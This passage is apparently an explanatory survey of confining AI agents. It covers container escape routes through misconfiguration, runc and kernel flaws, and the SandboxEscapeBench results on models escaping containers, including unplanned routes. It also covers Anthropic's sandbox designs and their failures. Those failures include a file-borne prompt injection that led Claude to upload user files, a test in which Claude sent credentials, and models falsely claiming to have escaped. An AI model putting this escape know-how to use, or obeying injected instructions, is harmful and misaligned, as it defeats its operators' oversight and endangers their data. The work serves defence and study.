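The runtime also removes most of root's capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides root's authority. Lin and colleagues counted 38, of which Docker left a container 14. A seccomp profile then blocks some system calls. In 2018 it still allowed more than 300, because Docker's developers can't know which programs a container will run. On many systems, AppArmor or SELinux, two similar parts of the kernel, adds rules about files and mounts.

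NCC Group's *Understanding Hardening Linux Containers* also lists user namespaces. Root is user number 0 inside the container, but a user namespace can map it to an ordinary number with no special powers outside. Docker has long left this off by default. Without it, root in the container has the same number as root on the host (the machine that runs the container). If a process running as root in the container gets hold of one of the host's files, the kernel checks its permissions as if it were root on the host.

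A container shares the host's kernel. If Ana lists the processes on her laptop, the agent's shell appears beside her word counter, and that kernel handles system calls from both. The CRA Guide, an online security handbook, therefore recommends thinking of containers as "process sandboxes" instead of lightweight virtual machines. Wheeler's *Cloud Security* (2014) notes that many people wrongly believe the two are the same. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and even an intruder who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, according to lecture notes from Rutgers University. A process that takes over the kernel beneath a container controls the host and every other container on it.

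By Anderson's standard, a container's reference monitor is the whole Linux kernel, plus the runtime that sets up the container and the person who chose its settings. *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* traces container escapes to the same three sources: kernel flaws, runtime flaws and misconfiguration.

### Settings that undo the confinement

Docker's privileged mode gives a container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and switches off the seccomp and AppArmor rules. People usually turn it on because a program failed without it, such as one that needs special hardware or starts its own containers. CNTT's *Security Guidance*, written for telecommunications networks, requires operators to prevent containers from running in privileged mode, loading code into the kernel, or mounting the host's directories. The fix is to find out which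 capability or device the program needs and grant only that.

Even one extra capability can weaken a container considerably. Programs that configure networks need a capability called network administration, which Docker withholds by default. Of 37 exploits that gave an attacker root's powers on ordinary Linux, 4 worked in Lin and colleagues' default containers, and another 7 would have worked with that capability added. An administrator who grants a capability may also loosen Docker's seccomp filter without editing the filter itself, because its profile permits some system calls only to containers that hold a matching capability.

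Another misconfiguration gives a container access to the service that manages containers. This service normally runs as root outside them and takes requests through a socket, a connection point that appears in the file tree. If the socket is placed inside a container, a process that can reach it can take control of the host by asking for a new container with none of the usual restrictions. The threat model of containerd, one such service, describes access to the socket as "root-equivalent" and treats whatever an authorised caller does with it as intended behaviour. The service isn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it has no rule for telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

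Coding agents make this mistake more tempting because building and testing container images is a normal part of software work. An agent doing that work needs a service that can start containers, and the host's own is the most readily available. Safer choices include a separate service without root privileges, or one that accepts only requests to build a particular project.

Host folders cause a less obvious problem. An agent has to edit real files, so the operator usually mounts a folder from the host inside the container. If Ana mounts the folder with her thesis, the agent can damage her thesis. If she mounts her whole home directory to save trouble, the agent gets her saved passwords and the settings files that her shell reads at login. By changing one of those settings files, the agent can make a program run outside the container with all of Ana's permissions. The remedy is to mount only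 the project, make it read-only where the task allows, and protect any files that programs outside the container will later run. Codex does the last of these by keeping Git's records read-only.

The kernel works correctly in all of these cases, so no update will fix them. Somebody has to read the settings and understand them, much as the administrator of a restricted shell had to know every permitted program. The CRA Guide warns that Docker is "very easy to misconfigure" and not really secure by default.

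### Runc and its leftover handles

Runc has root privileges on the host while it prepares a file tree that may contain hostile files and that other processes may be changing at the same time. This puts it in a similar position to a setuid program started by an untrusted user, and its published flaws are similar too.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed that a process in a container could overwrite the runc program on the host (CVE-2019-5736), and the host would later run the altered program as root. The process could reach the program file through a reference that runc exposed when it entered the container to start a process. The maintainers fixed this by making runc work from a protected copy of itself. A user namespace that kept the host's root out of the container also prevented the escape, because the process then lacked permission to write to the file.

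The January 2024 flaw in runc (CVE-2024-21626) resembled the problems raised in the chroot debates. Runc opened a host directory and did not close it before handing control to the container, so a container could start with its working directory outside its own file tree. Harris's 1983 check failed under the same condition. The maintainers closed the leaked handles and made runc confirm that the working directory was inside the container.

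In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), Sarai announced three more high-severity flaws on 5 November 2025, after notifying software vendors on 16 October. Linux presents many kernel settings as files, and a process that can write to certain ones can crash the host or take control of it. Runc hides these files from the container by mounting something harmless over them. The first flaw let an attacker replace the harmless item with a symbolic link, which led runc to expose a dangerous file (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, *runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025). The second allowed a similar substitution while runc set up the container's console. The third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes to the wrong file, and could also bypass AppArmor and SELinux.

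In each case, runc relied on a name after another process had changed what the name referred to. Garfinkel encountered the same problem with symbolic links in Janus. The general fix is also the same. The program keeps a handle to the file, confirms that it is the right file, and avoids looking up its name again, and it has to do this everywhere it uses a path. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes the third flaw to an incomplete fix for a problem from 2019, so part of the original mistake had survived for six years in a widely used Linux security program.

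CNCF reports that two other runtimes, youki and crun, were understood to have similar flaws. Different people wrote these runtimes, which suggests that the flaws come more from the difficulty of the task than from one team's carelessness. *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* examined 59 published vulnerabilities in 11 runtimes, because earlier researchers had looked mainly at misconfiguration and the kernel.

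Exploiting the 2025 flaws required some influence over how a container started, such as through a malicious image or a build file with unusual mount settings. An agent inside a running container normally has no such influence, but it may gain some if it writes a build file that a service outside the container then uses, a common arrangement in software companies. CNCF recommends updating runc, using user namespaces that exclude the host's root user, and not running programs as root inside the container. It says AppArmor and SELinux help partially.

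### Flaws in the shared kernel

Even if the runtime is correct and sensibly configured, a bug in any system call that a confined process is allowed to make may let it escape. Kamp and Watson acknowledged the same weakness in jails.

A 2017 flaw (CVE-2017-5123) was in waitid, an ordinary system call that programs such as shells routinely use to wait for another program to finish. The caller gives the kernel a memory address where it wants the result. The kernel had stopped checking that this address belonged to the caller's own memory, so a process could make the kernel write into kernel memory. Developers fixed the flaw by restoring the check. A seccomp profile could have blocked waitid, but that would have broken many normal programs. Two of the four exploits that succeeded in Lin and colleagues' default containers used this flaw.

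The CrackArmor flaws of 2026, which let ordinary users become root, were in AppArmor, a part of the kernel that containers use for protection. AppArmor restricts what a confined program can do, but it also adds kernel code that may contain mistakes, and every added layer brings some of this risk. A kernel flaw also played a part when OpenAI agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

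Containers also share parts of the kernel that no namespace or control group covers. Researchers have found that processes inside containers could read information about the whole host, and that one container could use up internal kernel records that the others also needed. These cases of incomplete mediation are usually less serious than a kernel takeover, but they make the channels that Lampson described in 1973 available between containers.

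Administrators fix a kernel flaw by installing a new kernel, usually with a restart. On a machine with fifty containers, the flaw exposes all of them until the administrator installs that one update, which protects them all.

### Known exploits inside default containers

Lin and colleagues tested how well containers withstand real attacks. In October 2017 they took the latest 100 Linux exploits in each of four categories from a public database. They removed those that made no sense in a container, such as attacks on browsers, which left 223. They then removed 41 that failed even on ordinary Linux, along with near-duplicates, except among attacks that gain root's powers. They ran the remaining 88 by hand on ordinary Linux and in Docker containers with default settings. In the container tests, they attacked vulnerable web applications and other programs from outside the container, and ran kernel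 exploits from inside it.

| Effect of the exploit | Worked on ordinary Linux | Still worked with a default container |
|---|---|---|
| Taking remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Revealing private information | 6 | 5 |
| Crashing or overloading something | 15 | 11 |
| Gaining root's powers | 37 | 4 |

One exploit appears in two rows, so the totals are 88 and 50. The overall success rate of 57 percent is a poor measure of confinement because most of the successes were attacks on a program inside the container, and a container does nothing to make that program less vulnerable. If someone gets a web server to run their commands, they control the web server whether or not it is in a container. Confinement depends on whether they can then get out of the container, and the last row is the best evidence on that.

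Only 4 of those 37 exploits worked. Namespaces and control groups, the features that define a container, blocked 8 of the 37. The reduced capabilities, seccomp and the AppArmor or SELinux rules blocked 32 between them, with some overlap. Many exploits did make their process root, but that root had only 14 of the 38 capabilities. Containers therefore resisted these attacks mostly by restricting what a process can do, and privileged mode removes those restrictions.

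Lin and colleagues then studied the 4 successful exploits together with the 7 that needed the network capability. All 11 obtained root's credentials through the same kernel function, and restricting that function stopped them all with negligible slowdown. However, an attacker who knew about the restriction would have had a reason to look for another way.

The kernels and the Docker version are at least nine years old, and the researchers deliberately used unpatched systems, so the results don't give the odds of escaping from a current container. The researchers also used exploits that other people had published for Linux in general. Sometimes a failed exploit only needs adapting to its environment, and a skilled attacker would try that. The figure of 4 in 37 therefore probably underestimates what such an attacker could have done with the same flaws.

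Comparisons with virtual machines have been harder to make. In *Measuring container security*, Edge (2018) observed that people made many claims about whether containers or virtual machines were safer but had done little to measure it. He described a measure proposed by Bottomley, a self-described "container evangelist" at IBM, which he thought was imperfect but a starting point. *SecQuant* combines an analysis of exploit code with experiments that show which system calls a container runtime passes through to the host. By 2025 there was enough work on container security for a 36-page survey of exploits, attacks and defences, *A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025).

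### Containers as one layer

Containers are appealing partly because they use few resources. They share a kernel, so each one needs no memory for its own operating system and starts about as fast as any other program. An operator can give every task a fresh container and delete it afterwards, which also discards most of what an agent may have broken or planted there. To patch a program, the operator builds a new image and restarts the containers that use it. Developers also use confinement more when it is fast and takes few resources. Without containers, a developer who finds a virtual machine too slow may run the agent directly on a laptop, where it has every permission the developer has.

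The security argument for containers is also respectable. NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guidance* (2022), on a system that manages large numbers of containers, credits this kind of infrastructure with "several flexibility and security benefits" over older designs. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard Containerisation* allows containers and sets minimum protections for them. A container that runs as an ordinary user, with a user namespace and no added capabilities, would have stopped several of the escapes described above. Like Codex's sandbox, it also covers every process a command starts. NVIDIA's red team considers checks in the harness insufficient without such coverage.

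On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. It warned that agents could find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC therefore encourages several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). For the riskiest work, it considers a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded to be the most robust choice.

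The NCSC also describes four levels of isolation for the computer an agent runs on. At the lowest level, the agent runs beside other work with nothing separating them, and at the highest it has dedicated hardware. Turner's account doesn't place containers on this scale, but a plain container must rank below the highest level because it shares a kernel with whatever else is on the machine. Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Recommendations for Securing Cloud Containers* (2021) advises operators to use physical or virtual machines to isolate containers from one another.

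The two positions are compatible. How much a container has to withstand depends on what an agent would gain by escaping. On a rented machine that holds one project, no passwords and no route to other systems, an agent that takes over the kernel gains very little. On Ana's laptop, the same escape would give the agent access to her email, her tax records and any work systems she is logged in to. Operators could often reduce the risk more easily by moving valuable things off the host than by choosing between containers and virtual machines, the comparison they tend to make.

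### Agents in plain containers today

Plain containers are a common choice for running agents, though there seems to be no public count of how many agents run in them. OpenAI's hosted service, which Xu and colleagues describe, runs the model's commands in containers, and bubblewrap gives Codex's local commands some of the same namespaces without Docker. But a product description that mentions a container doesn't show what the container runs on. According to the CRA Guide, some cloud companies, including Amazon, run customers' containers inside small virtual machines without making this obvious, and others use gVisor, which handles most system calls before they reach the host's kernel. akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's survey of the products on offer, calls the market "an exhaustive and exhausting ecosystem". An operator who wants to know whether an agent shares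 a kernel with anything important will often have to ask the supplier.

When agents run in plain containers, most escapes should come from misconfigured settings. An agent can escape through an exposed socket or a home directory mounted inside the container without exploiting a software flaw, and it can find either by looking around, as it already does at the start of many tasks. The next most common route should be published kernel and runtime flaws on machines that nobody has updated. Old exploits often failed in containers because they were written for ordinary machines, but a model that can read an error message and revise its code can adapt them better than a script can. SandboxEscapeBench, which tests language models in containers with deliberate weaknesses, is one way to check this ordering.

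As operators correct their settings, escapes should become rarer but more serious, and more of them should involve kernel flaws, because the kernel is most of what an agent can still attack in a carefully configured container on an updated host. Runtime flaws should matter mostly where an agent can influence how containers start, such as when its job is to build them.

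## SandboxEscapeBench, a measurement of container escape by language models

SandboxEscapeBench includes both insecure settings and published software flaws, so its results can show which of them a model can more easily use to escape. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it with a researcher at the University of Oxford and announced it on 23 March 2026. AISI's announcement, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, describes it as the first benchmark to examine sandbox escape systematically. An earlier set of 15 challenges, *SandboxBench*, already included eight container escapes, so the claim to be first depends largely on what "systematically" means.

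### A container inside a virtual machine

A model that escapes from a container running directly on the tester's machine gains access to that machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, therefore ran each container inside a virtual machine. They placed a file containing a secret line of text in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that submits the text has escaped from the container but is still inside the virtual machine. Only an exact match counts, because some models claim to have escaped when they haven't. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 70 percent of its failed runs.

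The model gets a shell in the container, usually as root. It can reach the internet and the virtual machine over the network, but it has no search tool. The researchers tell it that it is helping a security company, that it is in a container, and that its goal is to get out and read the file. They don't tell it which weakness the container has.

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks. Four use Kubernetes and concern orchestration, the management of many containers at once. Eight concern the runtime and its settings, including privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket, and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. The other six concern the kernel. All of the weaknesses were already public, so no task requires a zero-day. The researchers wrote a working solution for each task to make sure it was solvable.

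A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, based partly on how long an experienced professional would need. These estimates run from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. Two more experts later rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two levels of each other. The levels are still rough, since some level 3 tasks have longer time estimates than the two level 4 tasks.

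### The first results

Marchand and colleagues tested nine models, with five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2. Five runs is a small sample for any one task, but 30 successes in 30 runs across six tasks are unlikely to be luck. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, and the paper reports no successes at levels 4 and 5. Many runs cost about a dollar.

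At that price, an attacker could keep trying, but a few more runs with the same token limit would probably have changed little at level 3. Both models solved the same three of the seven tasks in nearly every run and never solved the other four, which included both runc flaws. Repeated attempts would help more if each had an independent 40 percent chance of success, because at least one of three would then succeed 78 percent of the time.

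Marchand and colleagues give more than one overall figure for Opus 4.5. One is 0.49, or 44 successes in 90 runs. Another is 56 percent, which they describe as a share of runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). The tenth task is at level 5, where the revised results show two successes in five runs, although the paper also states that nothing succeeded at that level. The revised results also give an overall rate of 0.52. Its published margins of error imply 44 successes in 84 runs, so the rate probably leaves out runs that technical errors interrupted.

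GPT-5.2 scored 0.27, well below the 0.50 of the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its agentic skills. Refusals probably explain part of the gap, though, so a low score doesn't show that a model was unable to escape. About 46 percent of GPT-5.2's runs contained something that looked like a refusal. It also stopped working before it ran out of tokens in 92 percent of its failures, while the Claude models in the first round continued until the limit.

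### Larger budgets and hints

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over very different tasks. On a single task, a model may fail every time until it has enough tokens to finish the necessary steps, and then succeed regularly.

One successful run by Opus 4.5 took 47 tool calls. The model tried several approaches that failed before it noticed that the container had an unnecessary privilege. It recalled a technique from 2014 that relied on this privilege, wrote a program to use it, and corrected the program when the first version failed. A test that stopped the run halfway would have recorded a failure, so a model's failure to escape on a small budget is weak evidence that agents working for hours will stay confined.

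In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each container had. Opus 4.5 doubled its success rate on the harder tasks and used far fewer tokens. GPT-5 did about as well overall as it had without hints, although the hints helped both models early in a run. Marchand and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had learned useful things about its surroundings by exploring, and that the hints led it to explore less. For Opus 4.5, at least, finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty. An agent that maintains servers may get the same help while working, because security scanners list unpatched flaws.

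### Newer models

The version of the paper revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 adds several newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs.

The 18 tasks can also be grouped by cause. Eight depend on bad settings or excessive privileges, and ten on a published flaw in the kernel or the container software. The revised results by cause are as follows.

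| Model | Token limit per run | Success against bad settings | Success against published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% |

Every model escaped more easily through bad settings than through published flaws. The best models in the first round could already exploit nearly all the bad settings, so almost all the improvement since then has come from published flaws. For example, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview exploited the 2024 runc flaw in every run, which none of the original nine models had done even once. But the newer models also had forty times as many tokens, and the success rates don't show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

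The figures also don't show how often real containers have either kind of weakness. They do suggest operators now have less time to install updates, because an unpatched container with sensible settings was a fairly good barrier against GPT-5 but is a poor one against Mythos Preview.

In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview had crashed its own sandbox. The crash typically came about a sixth of the way through the run, and the model could do nothing useful afterwards. Half of these failures were on the two level 4 tasks, both involving Kubernetes, so the model did worse at level 4 than at level 5. The other new models had the same problem less consistently. Across the group, 75 failed runs ended in a crash, and in 18 of them the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel. Some models then tried to tell the evaluation team what had happened.

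It is hard to say how many of the 14 runs would have succeeded in a sturdier sandbox. An escape attempt that crashes the machine has failed, and on a monitored system the crash would probably alert somebody. It can still be serious for the operator, because a crash of the shared kernel also stops every other container on the machine.

### Four routes that nobody planned

During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended ways to reach the file. Two used the virtual machine's login service, which the container could reach over the network and which still accepted well-known default credentials, so the models did not need to exploit the container. In the other two cases, the model used a different kernel flaw from the intended one, because the old kernels that the tasks required had several. Opus 4.5 did this even though ready-made code for the intended flaw was available to it.

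The researchers closed all four routes by changing the login settings, removing a kernel feature and taking away a privilege. They also read the transcripts of successful runs to check for other shortcuts. That method can find a route only after a model has used it.

AISI remarks on how easily such gaps appear, even in setups built by "security-conscious teams". The specialists had chosen each container's weakness themselves, but their list of ways out was incomplete. An operator with an ordinary container is unlikely to have a better list. The login service was a clear case of incomplete mediation, because the container limited files and processes but left open a network path to the machine underneath.

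The outer virtual machine was a better defence because it didn't depend on the list, and it contained all the models, including those that took unplanned routes.

### What the scores leave open

Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as the chance of a break-in at a defended company. They planted a weakness in every container, instructed the models to escape, and had no monitoring that might have caught a noisy attempt. But their agents were simple, with no web search or memory between sessions, so a better-equipped agent might do better.

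The benchmark's planted weaknesses are realistic. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found an accidentally exposed Docker service and used it to read protected files. That weakness was much like one of the benchmark's level 1 tasks.

All successful escapes in the first round used known weaknesses. The March version of the paper concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still appropriate for the models of the time. The evidence for this is rather weak, because a model with a known way out has little reason to look for a new one. The failures on the hard tasks are more informative, since those models could have used any route and didn't find a new flaw. But a direct test of the claim would need a container without a planted weakness, and none of the 18 tasks used one. The paper also advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation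 as insufficient by default, which is the safer advice because few developers can be sure that every setting is right.

No SandboxEscapeBench scores seem to have been published for models released since the revision, although AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests. Another test, SandboxEval, covered in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), checks whether code written by a model can leak data, change files or reach the network from inside a test harness. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) studies whether models leave a weakened sandbox without being asked, whereas SandboxEscapeBench measures only whether they can escape.

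SandboxEscapeBench did not cover escapes from the virtual machine itself. This omission is significant because operators who move agents out of plain containers in response to these results will often move them into virtual machines. Anthropic has begun testing that layer by having unreleased models search its virtualisation systems for ways out, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

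## How Anthropic confines Claude in three products

Anthropic runs Claude's commands behind a different boundary in each of three products. The chat service claude.ai uses gVisor, the coding agent Claude Code uses limits built into the user's operating system, and Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a virtual machine. Anthropic's May 2026 account describes how these designs performed, including several ways they failed. gVisor and virtual machines are stronger boundaries than a plain container because a confined program's system calls don't go directly to the host's kernel.

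### Keeping a program away from the host's kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel between a program and the real one. When a program asks to open a file, the request goes to an ordinary process named the Sentry. The Sentry does most of a kernel's work itself, including memory management and networking, and turns to the host's kernel only when it has to. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 211 Linux system calls that the Sentry offered to programs. It needed only 55 different host calls to provide them, and a seccomp filter blocked the rest.

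Those 55 did not include the calls for opening a file or creating a network socket, which gVisor's engineers regarded as common routes of attack. A separate helper opens permitted files and passes them to the Sentry. An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry therefore controls one heavily restricted process and needs another flaw to reach the host. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) applies this reasoning to a flaw in Linux's networking code. gVisor handles networking with its own code, so the traffic the exploit depended on would never have reached the host's networking code.

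This protection slows programs. Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. These figures are from 2019, but they help explain why a developer whose tools open thousands of small files might prefer another method of confinement.

The other approach is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The processor's hardware helps keep the virtual machine, or guest, separate from the host. Software called a hypervisor manages the guest and imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. To escape, an intruder needs a flaw in the hypervisor or something the operator has shared with the guest.

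Amazon's Lambda service runs short programs for many customers on the same hardware. Amazon built Firecracker to isolate these programs in virtual machines with less than the usual overhead, according to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020). QEMU, which often does the same job on Linux, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker has about 50,000, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). Firecracker's developers left out USB, displays and other devices that Lambda's customers don't need. Each virtual machine also runs inside an ordinary restricted process on the host.

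Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, compared how much these designs use the host's kernel by running the same processor, memory, network and file tests on each.

| Design | Host system calls allowed, of about 350 | Lines of host kernel code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | No filter | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
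| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

The last column is surprising because gVisor and Firecracker both ran more of the host's kernel code than an ordinary process did. But it covers only the code that ran during normal work, and an attacker would look for unusual requests. A program confined by gVisor or Firecracker can't make those requests to the host directly unless it first takes over the layer in between. Still, a few dozen system calls can reach a great deal of kernel code, so the number of permitted calls is only a rough guide to the attack surface.

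Virtual machines have had published escapes too. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that let a guest gain root on the host. Firecracker, which relies on KVM, had two flaws of its own that year. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error that might let root in the guest run code on the host under certain conditions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that sets up the restricted process around each virtual machine. As with earlier flaws in runc, the problem was the handling of a symbolic link, which could lead to files on the host being overwritten.

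### claude.ai: a temporary container on Anthropic's servers

Claude can write and run code while it answers a question in claude.ai. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main danger is that it might reach another customer's data or Anthropic's systems. Anthropic therefore treated the launch mostly as conventional security work. Its reviewers concentrated on the newer code around gVisor because well-funded attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years.

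Users don't approve individual commands here, and the main exception a customer can make to the confinement is network access. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* says that, by default, new Enterprise organisations have no network access and Team plans can reach only the services that supply software packages. An organisation's owner can change either setting. Anthropic advises cautious customers to start with the network off, then allow package downloads, and add other sites only as they need them.

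This is the easiest of the three products to confine because it does the least. Claude has no lasting workspace and can't edit a project on the user's disk, and those abilities are most of what people want from a coding agent.

### Claude Code: approvals, then a sandbox

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

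Careful users could also have approved 93 percent of requests, since most were probably harmless. The number of harmful requests users approved would be more informative, but it is much harder to count. Anthropic also found that experienced users let requests through automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They had apparently decided that watching for trouble was a better use of their attention than checking each step. Watching works only if they can follow what the agent is doing, which gets harder as its commands become more complex.

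Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt mechanism on macOS. Commands inside it can write to the project folder, and they can contact only approved sites. Most of these commands no longer need the user's permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84 percent.

By default, sandboxed commands can still read nearly the whole computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. If Ana keeps passwords in a file and hasn't blocked access to it, a command can read them, and only the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere. That limit depends on a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows or blocks each connection based on the site name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that approving a broad site such as GitHub can let data leak out.

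The sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start. It doesn't cover the feature that lets Claude operate the user's actual desktop, or Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which rely on the harness's permission checks. So the path-checking mistakes that affected file tools can still matter when the sandbox works perfectly.

Users can also let some commands run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it again outside. An organisation can turn this option off. Users can list commands that always run outside, and Anthropic suggests doing so for Docker, which doesn't work in the sandbox. That exception carries the same risk as an exposed Docker socket.

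If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because required software is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and, without asking, runs the commands unconfined. Organisations can set it to stop instead. Stopping would be the safer default, since people used to approving prompts are likely to miss a warning.

A newer option, auto mode, gives many of the approval decisions to a second model. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands but misses about 17 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

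### Cowork: a virtual machine, and what moved out of it

Most Cowork users are not programmers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't rely on them to judge and approve shell commands. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent, including the loop that calls the model, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and passwords stayed outside it in the computer's password store.

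In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, so a tired user or a persuasive injected instruction may cause a command to run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nobody could exempt a single command, although the user still controlled which folders to share.

With this design, when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and Claude couldn't help fix it. So Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them needed to communicate with other programs on the computer.

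Anthropic judged that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confined the code that Claude ran. That is fair for shell commands, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists file editing, web requests and local plugins among the operations that now run outside the virtual machine in local sessions, under the application's permission checks. Cowork has therefore become more like Claude Code, with a strong boundary around commands and checks in the harness for much of the rest.

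Most new Cowork sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers instead of in the local virtual machine. A proxy outside the sandbox handles all network traffic, and the sandbox's credentials expire within hours. Claude has to request files on the user's computer through the desktop application, which allows access only to connected folders. Local sessions remain for some existing users, but people with the newest version can't choose them, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. The change protects the user's computer from an escape, but it sends the files that Claude opens to Anthropic's servers.

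Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers activity logs instead, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Failures before and around the boundary

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before the user had answered. In the simplest case, the project's settings named a command to run automatically, and Claude Code read those settings during startup. A developer who had downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could end up running the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read project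 settings only after the user agrees. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, published 50 years earlier, explicitly covers startup.

The network limit had a simpler mistake. Anthropic publishes the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as Sandbox Runtime. Its documentation stated that an empty list of approved sites meant no network access, but an empty list left the network open. The code turned the limit on only if the list had at least one entry, according to a later account reposted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The safe design is to block everything by default and let each entry open one site.

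INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates this flaw at 1.8 out of 10, and version 0.0.16 of Sandbox Runtime fixed it. The low score is understandable, because the flaw did no harm until something in the sandbox tried to misuse the network. But it affected the people who most wanted to be cut off, those who had deliberately left the list empty. The researcher's blog post *allowedDomains* criticizes Anthropic for fixing Claude Code in version 2.0.55 under a note about looking up site names, with no security notice. Users who had relied on the limit were therefore unlikely to learn that it had never worked.

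Cowork later leaked data through a site that it was supposed to contact. Its proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy checked the upload's destination and allowed it because the address was on its list.

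Approving an address, one of Lampson's legitimate channels, allows the use of everything the service there can do, including storing files for strangers. Anthropic added another proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry that session's credential. The proxy had to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish these uploads from any other customer's. This fix suits a service that Anthropic runs, but an operator who approves somebody else's service may have no comparable way to limit requests to one account.

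In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, with no software flaw involved. The runs all used the same prompt, so 96 percent is not a general success rate for such tricks. The test does show how little the model's training helped when the harmful request came from its own user, whom it normally has good reason to obey.

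Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network addresses could have stopped this reliably. But those limits must not depend on the same user's approval. By default, the sandbox's proxy asks the user whether to allow an unfamiliar site, and an employee who already trusts the prompt may well say yes. Administrators can set Claude Code to refuse unapproved sites without asking. When colleagues discussed the prompt on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that other agents read those messages, so the researchers added a marker to show whether any agent had picked up the prompt.

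### Did the hardened parts hold?

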